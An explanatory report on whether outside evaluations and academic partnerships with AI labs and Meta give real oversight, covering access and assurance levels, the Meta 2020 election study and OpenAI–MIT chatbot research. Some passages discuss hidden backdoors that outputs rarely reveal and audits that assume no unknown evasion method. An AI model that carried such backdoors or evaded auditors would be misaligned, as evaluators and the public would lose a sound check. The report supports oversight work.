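# Outside partnerships with AI labs: when they provide real oversight and when only reputational cover

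## What counts as oversight, and what as cover

In an outside partnership, an AI lab lets people it does not employ study its products, test its models or review its safety work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all formed such partnerships, and labs often cite the results in system cards, the technical documents they publish with a new model. Much of this is voluntary. The lab and its partner set the terms, usually in a confidential contract, so "independently tested" can describe anything from a few days of questioning a chatbot to months of work with internal records.

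The case for bringing in outsiders is that a company deciding whether its own product is safe to sell has an obvious reason to go easy on it. In a workshop keynote, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said the standard practice is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

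Three kinds of partner do most of this work. University researchers want data and computing power that only the companies have, and results they can publish. The company gets their expertise and a link to an institution that people tend to trust more than they trust the company. Nonprofit evaluators test models or review a company's safety claims. METR, for example, measures how much substantial work AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio tests models for biological capabilities that might help someone cause harm. These evaluators want to see a model early enough to warn people about it. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, want early notice of threats to national security. Companies gain specialist testers and the goodwill of a government that may later regulate them. The companies themselves describe narrower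 aims. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, lists confirmation of safety claims, independent methods and extra expertise, all "where appropriate".

### Two things a partnership can produce

Outsiders provide oversight when they can find unwelcome facts, make them known, and affect what the company does. An evaluator provides little oversight if they are barred from telling anyone about the faults they find, or if they can publish freely but only about a product nobody was worried about.

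Reputational cover, also called credibility laundering, is the public trust a company gains from a partnership beyond what the partnership could have checked. Cover comes in degrees, and the same partnership can provide a real check on one question and unearned trust on several others. Cover doesn't require bad intent, unlike two older accusations modelled on "greenwashing". Ethics-washing is the display of principles, ethics boards or academic ties by a company that wants to look responsible without changing its conduct. Safety-washing is the same practice using safety research and safety tests. Both terms accuse someone of insincerity, which is hard to prove. The terms of a partnership can help show whether the public's trust went beyond what was checked.

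A partnership can also produce good research without providing oversight. A university study of how people use a chatbot may be careful, open and useful to science without checking anything the company has promised. The study is still worthwhile, but it shouldn't be counted as evidence that outsiders are overseeing the company. Conversely, a week of rough testing that no journal would publish may find a fault that delays a release.

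Six questions help to tell the two apart:

1. Who set the scope of the work?
2. What could the outsiders see, and what could they verify?
3. Who paid, and what else do the outsiders depend on?
4. Who could stop or alter publication?
5. Who could end the arrangement?
6. Did a finding oblige anyone to act?

Scope comes first because outside reviewers won't find problems they have agreed not to look for. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a narrow scope lets a company keep its commitments in form but not in substance. They want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry as problems turn up.

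An outside partner can see a lab's claim without being able to verify it. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could pass on that assurance, but it would have needed the results themselves to check it.

The question about money covers more than fees. Outsiders may also rely on the company for free model use, computing power or data, and nearly all of them rely on its goodwill for access. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a fee that does not depend on the result is not enough, because an auditor may suspect that getting the next job does. They cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients.

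Publication rights vary widely. Under a publication review, the company reads a report before it comes out. The review may be only for correcting errors or removing secrets, or the company's approval may be required for the whole report. A veto lets the company block the report. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids an evaluator from revealing what the company has shared. Some terms may allow a silent exit, in which the company leaves an assessment without the public hearing of it, so outsiders cannot tell an abandoned assessment from one that never began.

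Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the UK and US government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Those fixes count as an effect of the testing even if no rule required them, but a company with no duty to act can also leave a problem unfixed.

For many partnerships, some of the answers are unknown because the contracts are private. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that companies sometimes did not even name the evaluators they had used. Even if an evaluator had every right it needed, the public has no way of telling and so has little basis for trust.

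### A true report that misleads

An invented case shows how cover can arise without anybody lying. Suppose a company, Halden, is about to release a chatbot and asks a respected nonprofit to test whether the chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. Halden gives the testers a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, so that refusals don't stop them from measuring what the chatbot can do. They have six weeks, choose their own methods, take no money and may publish whatever they find. Halden even agrees to hold back the release if the result is bad. The testers correctly report that the chatbot offers little help beyond what a textbook does.

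Meanwhile, Halden's engineers have been using a stronger, unreleased model that can edit the company's code and run programs on its servers. Nobody outside Halden knows this model exists, and it is the company's biggest risk. The nonprofit's contract covered only the chatbot, but when Halden's launch post says that outside experts have examined "our approach to safety", readers will think the nonprofit has vouched for the whole company.

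Halden does well on five of the six questions, but the arrangement still provides reputational cover because Halden set the scope. Brundage and colleagues call this error portfolio blindness, in which an audit establishes that the most visible system is under control but misses a riskier one elsewhere. They also describe three related problems. A company can change a model's filters or tools after the test, so the result no longer applies to the product. It can combine parts that are safe on their own into an unsafe system. Or it can guard its unreleased models poorly even though it guards its public product well.

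ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, advises evaluators to state explicitly which risks they tested for and the contexts in which the results hold. Such a statement in the nonprofit's report would help careful readers see what the report left out, but it wouldn't reach people who read only Halden's post.

### Access levels: what the company hands over

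Researchers and evaluators have published several yardsticks that help answer parts of these questions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three access levels, AL1 to AL3, partly because an EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The paper usefully treats the model itself, information about the model, and time as separate parts of access.

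A common distinction separates three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators see only its outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some of its internals, and with white-box access, they see all of them and can retrain the model as they like.

AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information. Before release, evaluators can question the model, including helpful-only versions and copies saved at different points in training. They can switch off safety filters and read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The company tells them which topics it left out of the training data, gives them the model's standing instructions, and makes assertions about its internal tests.

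AL2 adds grey-box access, which lets evaluators retrain the model on their own data and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. Retraining can draw out abilities that ordinary questions do not reach. The company also describes in detail how it ran its internal tests.

At AL3, evaluators have white-box access, so they can inspect and change the model's internal states. They also get full internal test reports, transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

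The argument for giving evaluators deeper access is that questions alone can sample only a tiny part of what a model might do. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which white-box methods exposed harmful behaviour that question-and-answer testing had missed. Those studies used openly available models. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model, so how much it would add there was still partly a guess.

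Practice looked weakest on time. AL1 and AL2 both call for at least 20 business days, and AL3 for more. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about a week. An evaluation can therefore meet AL1's standard for model access but fall far short of its standard for time, and a single label for "access" would hide this. Extensive internal documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them. Documents also can't replace access to the model, because a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by some trigger, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the entire training dataset.

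### Assurance levels: how far the auditor takes the company's word

Brundage and colleagues, also writing in January 2026, instead use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. That confidence depends largely on what the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor still has to assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
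| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, internal records, interviews with staff | The parts examined are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
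| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspections at short notice and checks on the hardware itself | Nobody has an evasion method wholly unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues offered their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 matched the best existing practice when they wrote. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, thought AAL-3 very difficult, and judged AAL-4 infeasible for the time being.

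The important dividing line is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness, such as a gap between a company's policy and its paperwork or, at AAL-2, a flattering selection of test results, but they are unlikely to catch deliberate concealment. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the company is safe.

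The two scales have similar labels and are easy to confuse, but the same arrangement can rate high on one and low on the other. White-box access to Halden's chatbot would have rated high on Charnock's scale. But the testers would have learned nothing from it about the model in the engineers' office, and they would still have had to trust Halden that no such model existed.

### AEF-1: minimum conditions for an evaluation

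In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, released AEF-1, a standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its central requirement on access, that evaluators have enough to assess the characteristics they are testing. Depending on the evaluation, this may include the company's earlier internal results and what it knows about the system's weaknesses. AEF-1 does not specify when each kind of access is necessary, a gap that Charnock and colleagues try to fill with their levels of access.

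SecureBio helped write AEF-1, and its published principles show what following the standard involves. It asks for access to models without safety filters, and its report discloses if the access it got was too limited. It sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs, always discloses whether it did, and never lets payment depend on the result. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. Companies read the report in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes something, it adds a redaction statement on whether the removal materially affects the conclusions. It also goes beyond AEF-1 by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's, where disclosure is appropriate, to prevent its findings from being taken out of context.

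These terms partly answer the first four questions. But SecureBio's list omits what a company must do after a bad result, and an evaluator could hardly impose such a duty alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to a range of evaluation projects and found that it fits some of them imperfectly, because its drafters had evaluations of developers' systems in mind. A university study of how a product affects its users is even further from that purpose.

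Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and George Balston worked on both AEF-1 and the assurance levels, and Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both the assurance levels and the access levels. Several of these people work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing. Their agreement that evaluators need more access is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be, though their reasons can still be judged on their merits.

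### The case for limiting access and publication

Companies have good reason to be cautious about outside access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to list the risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google. Somebody could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from what they learned, tamper with it, or find ways past its safeguards. An evaluator could leak material by accident, lose control of a password, or keep access after the job had ended. Any of these could help criminals or a hostile state. Charnock and colleagues think a leak through an evaluator is unlikely, but that people who test several companies' models may unintentionally carry know-how between them. It is also dangerous to lend a helpful-only model to the wrong person.

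Publishing a full account of a test also carries risks, because the account might name a pathogen or describe a safeguard weakness that the company has not yet fixed.

An outside evaluation also takes staff time. Somebody at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise, and the people who know how to do this are often busy with the release. A long evaluation can delay a launch. The company can also change the model so much during those 20 days that the evaluators end up having tested a different model from the one it releases.

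Charnock and colleagues' list of security risks includes damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour by its model became public. This risk does not belong with the others, although it would also harm the company. Outsiders who cannot cause such damage cannot make unwelcome facts known, so limiting their access to prevent it limits oversight.

Most of the proposed solutions to the security worry come from other industries. Evaluators can work through an interface that leaves the model on the company's own servers, or in a supervised room on its premises. They can use accounts that expire, see only what their task requires, sign NDAs and let the company log what they do. A single liaison officer and standard contract terms would save staff time. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" with such measures. They also suggest that the benefits of wider access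 may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often undertake outside assessments that no law requires. That inference is shaky, because a company might volunteer for a shallow assessment that earns it a good deal of trust for little money.

Safeguards meant to make outside evaluation possible can also weaken it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes company-managed devices, activity logs and terms for withdrawing access, but warns that too much company control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence. An activity log that would expose theft, for example, also shows the company what the evaluators are probing. Brundage and colleagues want testing environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the tests.

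Technical tools might one day satisfy both sides by letting evaluators run private tests on a model they cannot copy, without the company seeing the questions. These tools are at an early stage. In a 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit OpenMined used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and substituted five rows of sample data for a confidential biosecurity test, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A later collaboration on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite published its method but no score.

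The remedy for publication is simpler and needs no new technology. The public can have a redacted report while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full text. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

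## Meta and university researchers: the 2020 US election study

In August 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, announced that it would work with university researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. The team would change what consenting users saw and survey them before and after the vote. The study examined the algorithms that rank posts in a feed, not chatbots, but the arrangement resembled the one AI labs now offer universities. This partnership is much easier to judge than most because both sides published their terms and an observer followed the work for three years.

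### How the partnership worked

Meta's researchers started the project, having already studied many of the same questions inside the company. Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who served as the project's observer, said they brought in academics mainly for credibility (Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*).

Meta found its partners through Social Science One, which arranges research between companies and universities and had worked with Facebook since 2018. Its founders recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker, who both chaired Social Science One committees, then picked 15 colleagues. Meta had no right to reject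 any of them, though Wagner noted that one could still call scholars from that circle "pre-vetted by Meta".

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, describes the terms in full. Meta paid for recruitment, data collection and participants' fees. It paid the academics nothing, not even for student assistants or time off from teaching. This removed one source of pressure on them, but it also limited who could take part. Wagner pointed out that the academics had university money for research assistants and a PR firm, which scholars in many other countries would not have had.

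From March 2020 the academics proposed studies, and Meta's researchers told them what was feasible. They settled on four subjects: misinformation and knowledge, polarisation, political participation, and beliefs about democracy. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) gives the academics' account, in which Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. According to Wagner, the team could take things out of the existing product, but Meta would not agree when some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether these made polarisation better or worse.

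The team registered its hypotheses and planned analyses on 23 September 2020, the day before the feed experiments began. Registering them in advance makes it hard to drop an awkward result quietly. The plans stayed sealed until the papers came out.

Each paper's core authors, all academics, made the final decisions on the plan and the text if the team disagreed. Meta reviewed the papers before publication but could not veto them, and it could ask for changes only to protect confidential or personal information. Confidentiality still kept the academics from publishing some results. Allcott and colleagues had planned to report how many minutes a day people spent on Facebook and Instagram. Meta regards those figures as sensitive business information, so the paper gives each person's use relative to the average instead.

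Only Meta's staff handled the raw data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them direct access to users' records, but the election team ruled that out because it would have put the academics on Meta's payroll. Meta's researchers wrote the code that turned raw records into tables. The academics reviewed that code, watched some analyses through screen sharing and, where possible, reran them on a secure Meta system using data stripped of identifying details. They could catch mistakes in what they were shown, but they could not independently confirm that the tables matched the underlying records.

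The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, academics writing a paper for *Science* asked for data on who follows whom and understood that Meta had refused. After the journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that they could have used network data, and that another of the project's papers was using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

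### What the experiments found

The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* on 27 July 2023, about two years later than planned. The lead researchers said that sorting the data had taken much longer than expected, according to the journalist Mathew Ingram, and the team had also extended the project after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Three of the papers reported experiments that changed volunteers' feeds for three months around the election. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Meta advertised the study to 14.6 million Facebook users and that 193,880 of them (1.3%) agreed to take part.

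Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led an experiment that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which showed the newest posts first. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less. They spent 37% more time each day than the average monthly user in the US, compared with 73% more for those who kept the ranked feed. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of political content by 15.2% and the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, from 2.6% of the feed. Uncivil posts fell by 43%. The change of feed did not significantly affect people's political knowledge or their polarisation, including affective polarisation (dislike of the other party and its supporters).

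The same three academics led a second experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. The proportion of political news fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news as a result, probably because reshares also carry a lot of reliable reporting. Their polarisation did not change significantly.

The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), involved 23,377 Facebook users. Meta's software estimated each person's politics, and for half of them the researchers pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their leaning. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the comparison group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because sources with no clear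 leaning filled much of the gap. Treated users also interacted more often with the like-minded posts they still saw. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes. They could rule out changes larger than 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift compared with how much people's answers normally differ.

The fourth paper, an observational study, tracked political news links across Facebook and found that conservatives and liberals often saw quite different ones. Of the widely posted political links that Meta's fact-checking partners had rated false, 97% reached more conservatives than liberals, though such links were a very small share of the total.

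The experiments provide good evidence that these particular changes, made for three months near the end of a presidential campaign, had little effect on people's attitudes, but much weaker evidence about Facebook's overall effect on politics. Nyhan and colleagues wrote that they could not measure the influence of years of earlier use. For ethical reasons, they had also reduced like-minded content rather than increased it, and an increase might polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them. Wagner added that an election is probably the hardest time to find a fall in polarisation.

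### "Independence by permission"

Meta's public account of the results was much less cautious. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), the company's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research finding "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". Wagner replied that nobody serious had claimed social media was the only cause. He and the journal *Science* both thought some of Clegg's statements went beyond the papers.

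Some headlines were even blunter. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* quotes Politico's "Facebook doesn't make people more partisan" and The Atlantic's "So maybe Facebook didn't ruin politics". Clegg also assured readers that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger counted 18 uses of "independent" in Meta's press release.

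The academics tried to keep their distance from Meta's publicity. They hired their own PR team and refused to meet Meta's. When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected strongly, and Meta waited. But the academics had final say only over the papers, so Meta could describe the results as it liked. The partnership gave Meta reputational cover when Meta turned careful null results about three changes to a feed into general reassurance about Facebook and democracy.

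Wagner published his verdict, titled "Independence by permission", in *Science* alongside the papers. He had attended 350 virtual meetings and two days of in-person meetings, more than 500 hours in all, and conducted 41 interviews. It is slightly unclear who appointed him. Meta said that it had invited him, while Allcott and colleagues write that "we appointed" him. They add that he was neither a paid employee of Meta nor a member of the academic team.

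Wagner judged the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking". He also concluded that nobody should use the project as a model, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed. Meta had funded the research, kept the raw data and guided the order of the work. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first and told Wagner that these were probably the papers least likely to show large effects. This order had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to it. But it meant that the public saw the most reassuring results first, while a broad study of how information moved through Facebook was delayed.

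The academics defended the integrity of the work, stressing in their joint release that Meta could not censor findings and that academic lead authors had the final say. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that they also said the project showed the huge value of opening such data to research, but that people involved warned against basing future collaborations on its model. Wagner agreed that the papers were trustworthy, but objected that Meta had decided whether there would be any papers and would decide again for any future project.

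### The dispute over emergency ranking changes

A more serious problem came to light in 2024, when Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election, some of them while the experiments were running. Guess and his co-authors had not reported these changes, which Meta called "break-glass" measures. The measures were temporary and were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible as claims of voter fraud spread.

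This matters for the chronological feed experiment because its comparison group had the ranked feed. If Meta was reducing misinformation in the ranked feed partway through the experiment, the chronological feed would look worse than it would have in an ordinary month. Readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

To estimate the size of the problem, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that records views of news links. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in the months after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is the same gap as the 68.8% rise mentioned earlier but calculated relative to the chronological feed. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop, and if it applied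 throughout the experiment, the normal ranked feed would still have carried about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. By this rough estimate, the emergency measures would account for a little under half of the gap.

The true figure could be higher or lower, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the experiment began weeks before the drop did. Bagchi and colleagues also note that the drop might have been larger without a surge of election misinformation. The effect on the attitude results is harder to estimate, because nobody knows whether a chronological feed would have changed people's views compared with Facebook's usual, less restrained ranking.

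This criticism probably applies less to the other two experiments, because both groups in each experiment kept a ranked feed and the emergency measures presumably affected both. But their results also come from an unusual few months on Facebook.

Guess and his co-authors had partly answered this criticism in the original paper by acknowledging that results might differ if the comparison were with another ranking system. That caveat covers other algorithms at other times, but readers could not learn from it that the algorithm changed during the study. *Science* published the criticism with an editorial, "Context matters in social media", acknowledging that the emergency measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

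Bagchi and colleagues worry that a company could change its feed to influence a study, though they do not accuse Meta of doing so. The academics had to commit to their plans in advance, but Meta had no duty to record what it did to the product, and the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. Preregistration protects readers from researchers who adjust an analysis after seeing the data, but not from a company that adjusts the product being studied.

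According to a summary, Munger's *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* raises a related objection. Munger admires the craft of the studies but argues that platforms change too fast for anyone to repeat the research, so even very precise estimates may be a poor guide to Facebook a few years later. He would rather have regulators compel platforms to measure and disclose their own effects.

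### Later papers and access after 2023

The rest of the project has appeared slowly. Clegg said in 2023 that there would be 16 papers, but Iyer's primer, as updated in May 2025, lists six. The fifth, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2024), recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and randomly assigned some of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the vote. Those who deactivated took less part in politics, mainly online. People who left Facebook knew less about general news but may also have believed less of the misinformation circulating online.

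The sixth paper traced how information and misinformation spread on Facebook. The *US 2020 Election Study* page of NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics lists another journal article, on deceptive networks that reached millions of people. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, published in 2025, found that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

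Outsiders can check some of this work. The University of Michigan holds de-identified data from the project, and its archive, not Meta, decides who may use them. Applicants need ethical approval from a university and must be studying elections or validating the original findings. This is better than having to ask Meta for access, although Meta still prepared the tables the data come from.

In 2023, Meta launched test versions of its Content Library, which lets approved researchers search public posts for new research. But NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (2024) listed CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for following how posts spread, among the data sources that had disappeared or become less accessible. Bagchi and colleagues reported that Facebook had not updated their study's dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat their check on a later election.

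Other researchers have run experiments without a platform's consent. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a tool that reorders a person's feed on X as it loads. They tested it for ten days on 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and making these posts more or less prominent changed how participants felt about the other party.

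Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues ran another independent experiment in 2023, with 4,965 X users. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the effects of the ranked feed persisted after people went back to a chronological one. If the effects of Facebook's ranking last in a similar way, switching it off for three months in 2020 could not have undone any influence it had already had. Both experiments make it harder to treat the 2020 results as a general finding about social media, though they do not refute the Meta studies, because X is a different platform and both experiments came later.

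### The six questions

The academics had strong rights over publication, weaker ones over scope and data, and no power to make Meta act on what they found.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | The academics chose the questions, but within a subject and a country that Meta had agreed to. Meta refused tests of new features and guided the order of the papers. |
| What could outsiders see and verify? | They saw code, aggregated figures and de-identified data. They could not check the raw records, and Meta had no duty to register changes to its ranking. |
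| Who paid? | Meta paid for the research but not for the academics' time. They still relied on a great deal of in-kind support from its staff and systems. |
| Who could stop or alter publication? | Academic authors controlled the text. Meta had no veto, but it could keep confidential figures out. |
| Who could end the arrangement? | Meta ran the platform and held the data, so the work needed its continued cooperation. Facebook (2020) did not explain in its announcement what would happen if it withdrew. |
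| Did a finding oblige anyone to act? | No. Facebook promised only to consider the research among other input when it changed its products. |

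## OpenAI and universities: a joint experiment and a grant programme on chatbots and wellbeing

OpenAI has worked with academics in two different ways on how chatbots affect people's wellbeing. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies on people who turn to ChatGPT for company or emotional support. The MIT academics could experiment with OpenAI's own product, but they designed and analysed the research jointly with OpenAI's staff. In December, OpenAI offered grants to researchers outside the company who study AI and mental health, but its terms offer them only money.

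### How OpenAI and MIT divided the work

Both papers have the same eleven authors, seven from MIT and four from OpenAI. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) mainly analyses OpenAI's records of how people used the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 981 participants.

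The OpenAI authors carried out the platform analysis and consulted the MIT authors about the survey questions, according to the contribution statement in Phang and colleagues' paper. The two teams designed and ran the trial together and shared the analysis. They jointly obtained approval from an outside ethics board and registered their hypotheses in advance, after piloting the procedure with about 100 people.

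The public account was slightly different. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a post written jointly with OpenAI, calls the project a collaboration but credits the trial to "the team from the MIT Media Lab". A reader could easily conclude that academics had tested ChatGPT without the company's help.

Phang and colleagues don't say in their acknowledgements who paid for the trial. Each participant who finished received $100, so these payments alone came to about $98,000. The study also depended on OpenAI's product, because participants used ChatGPT accounts set up for the trial. Meta and its academic partners had published a rule that academic authors would settle disagreements over each paper. Neither Phang and colleagues' paper nor the joint post gives such a rule, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI could have held the results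 back.

### What OpenAI found in its own records

OpenAI wanted to measure how often people used ChatGPT emotionally without staff reading private conversations. Phang and colleagues wrote 25 classifiers, each an instruction for a language model to look for one thing in a conversation. Five covered broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence. The other 20 covered narrower signs, such as the chatbot calling the user "honey", and ran only if a related broad classifier had found something. The team ran about 36 million checks on more than three million conversations and kept the labels, linked to internal user numbers, but not the text.

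The analysis covered English conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Phang and colleagues compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who on at least one day had ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages sent. They also surveyed both groups with a short pop-up, which 4,076 people answered.

Power users showed more signs of emotional use on every classifier. But among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never, while a small number triggered them in more than half. Survey respondents who considered ChatGPT a friend also tended to show more of these signs. Most users changed little over the months of the study, while a few became more emotional in their use and others less so. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the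 chatbot or something in the users' lives had caused these changes.

The joint post summed this up as "Emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare in real-world usage". That fairly describes the share of conversations, and it probably holds for typed chats too, since a preliminary check had found most of these signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations. It is less reassuring about the number of people affected, because ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand had come to depend on it, that would be more than 400,000 people.

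The post also described an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". Each conversation went through several checks, and this figure is probably the 36 million checks rounded up. If so, the post made the evidence sound much larger than it was.

Outsiders can do little to check any of this. OpenAI published the classifier instructions, so other researchers can try them on conversations they have collected themselves. But those researchers can't rerun the classifiers on OpenAI's conversations or find out how often the labels there were wrong. Phang and colleagues validated each classifier only on a small set of internal examples. They acknowledged that the classifiers make mistakes, but pointed out that the labels broadly agreed with what users said in the survey. That agreement is useful evidence, though it comes from only about 400 survey respondents who mostly spoke English.

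### What the trial found

The trial could test whether changing the chatbot changes the user, which the platform data could not show. The researchers randomly gave each participant a version of ChatGPT with a warm, engaging voice, one with a more distant and professional voice, or one with text only. They also randomly assigned one of three tasks. Some participants got a daily personal topic, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got a practical topic, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. The researchers asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

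Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

- loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4
- contact with family and friends, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5
- problematic use, meaning signs of addiction such as preoccupation and withdrawal, from 1 to 5

In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that the experimental conditions had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

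The results announced in March had been more complicated. Phang and colleagues wrote that voice users ended up with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text users, once the analysis adjusted for how long each person had used ChatGPT. That adjustment is risky because participants chose how long to talk after the researchers had assigned them a version. The engaging voice with no set task was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. If an engaging voice leads people to talk for longer, comparing only people with similar usage removes part of the voice's effect, and the groups being compared are no longer random.

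The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and change in socialising was modest, at −0.217 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Differences in usage therefore accounted for about 5% of the variation in how much people's socialising changed. Low socialising may also partly explain heavy use, because people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09).

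Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people, according to the press report *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*. The researchers had not assigned anyone to use the chatbot more or less, and they had no comparison group that didn't use one. Without that group, they also can't attribute the slight average drop in participants' loneliness over four weeks to ChatGPT.

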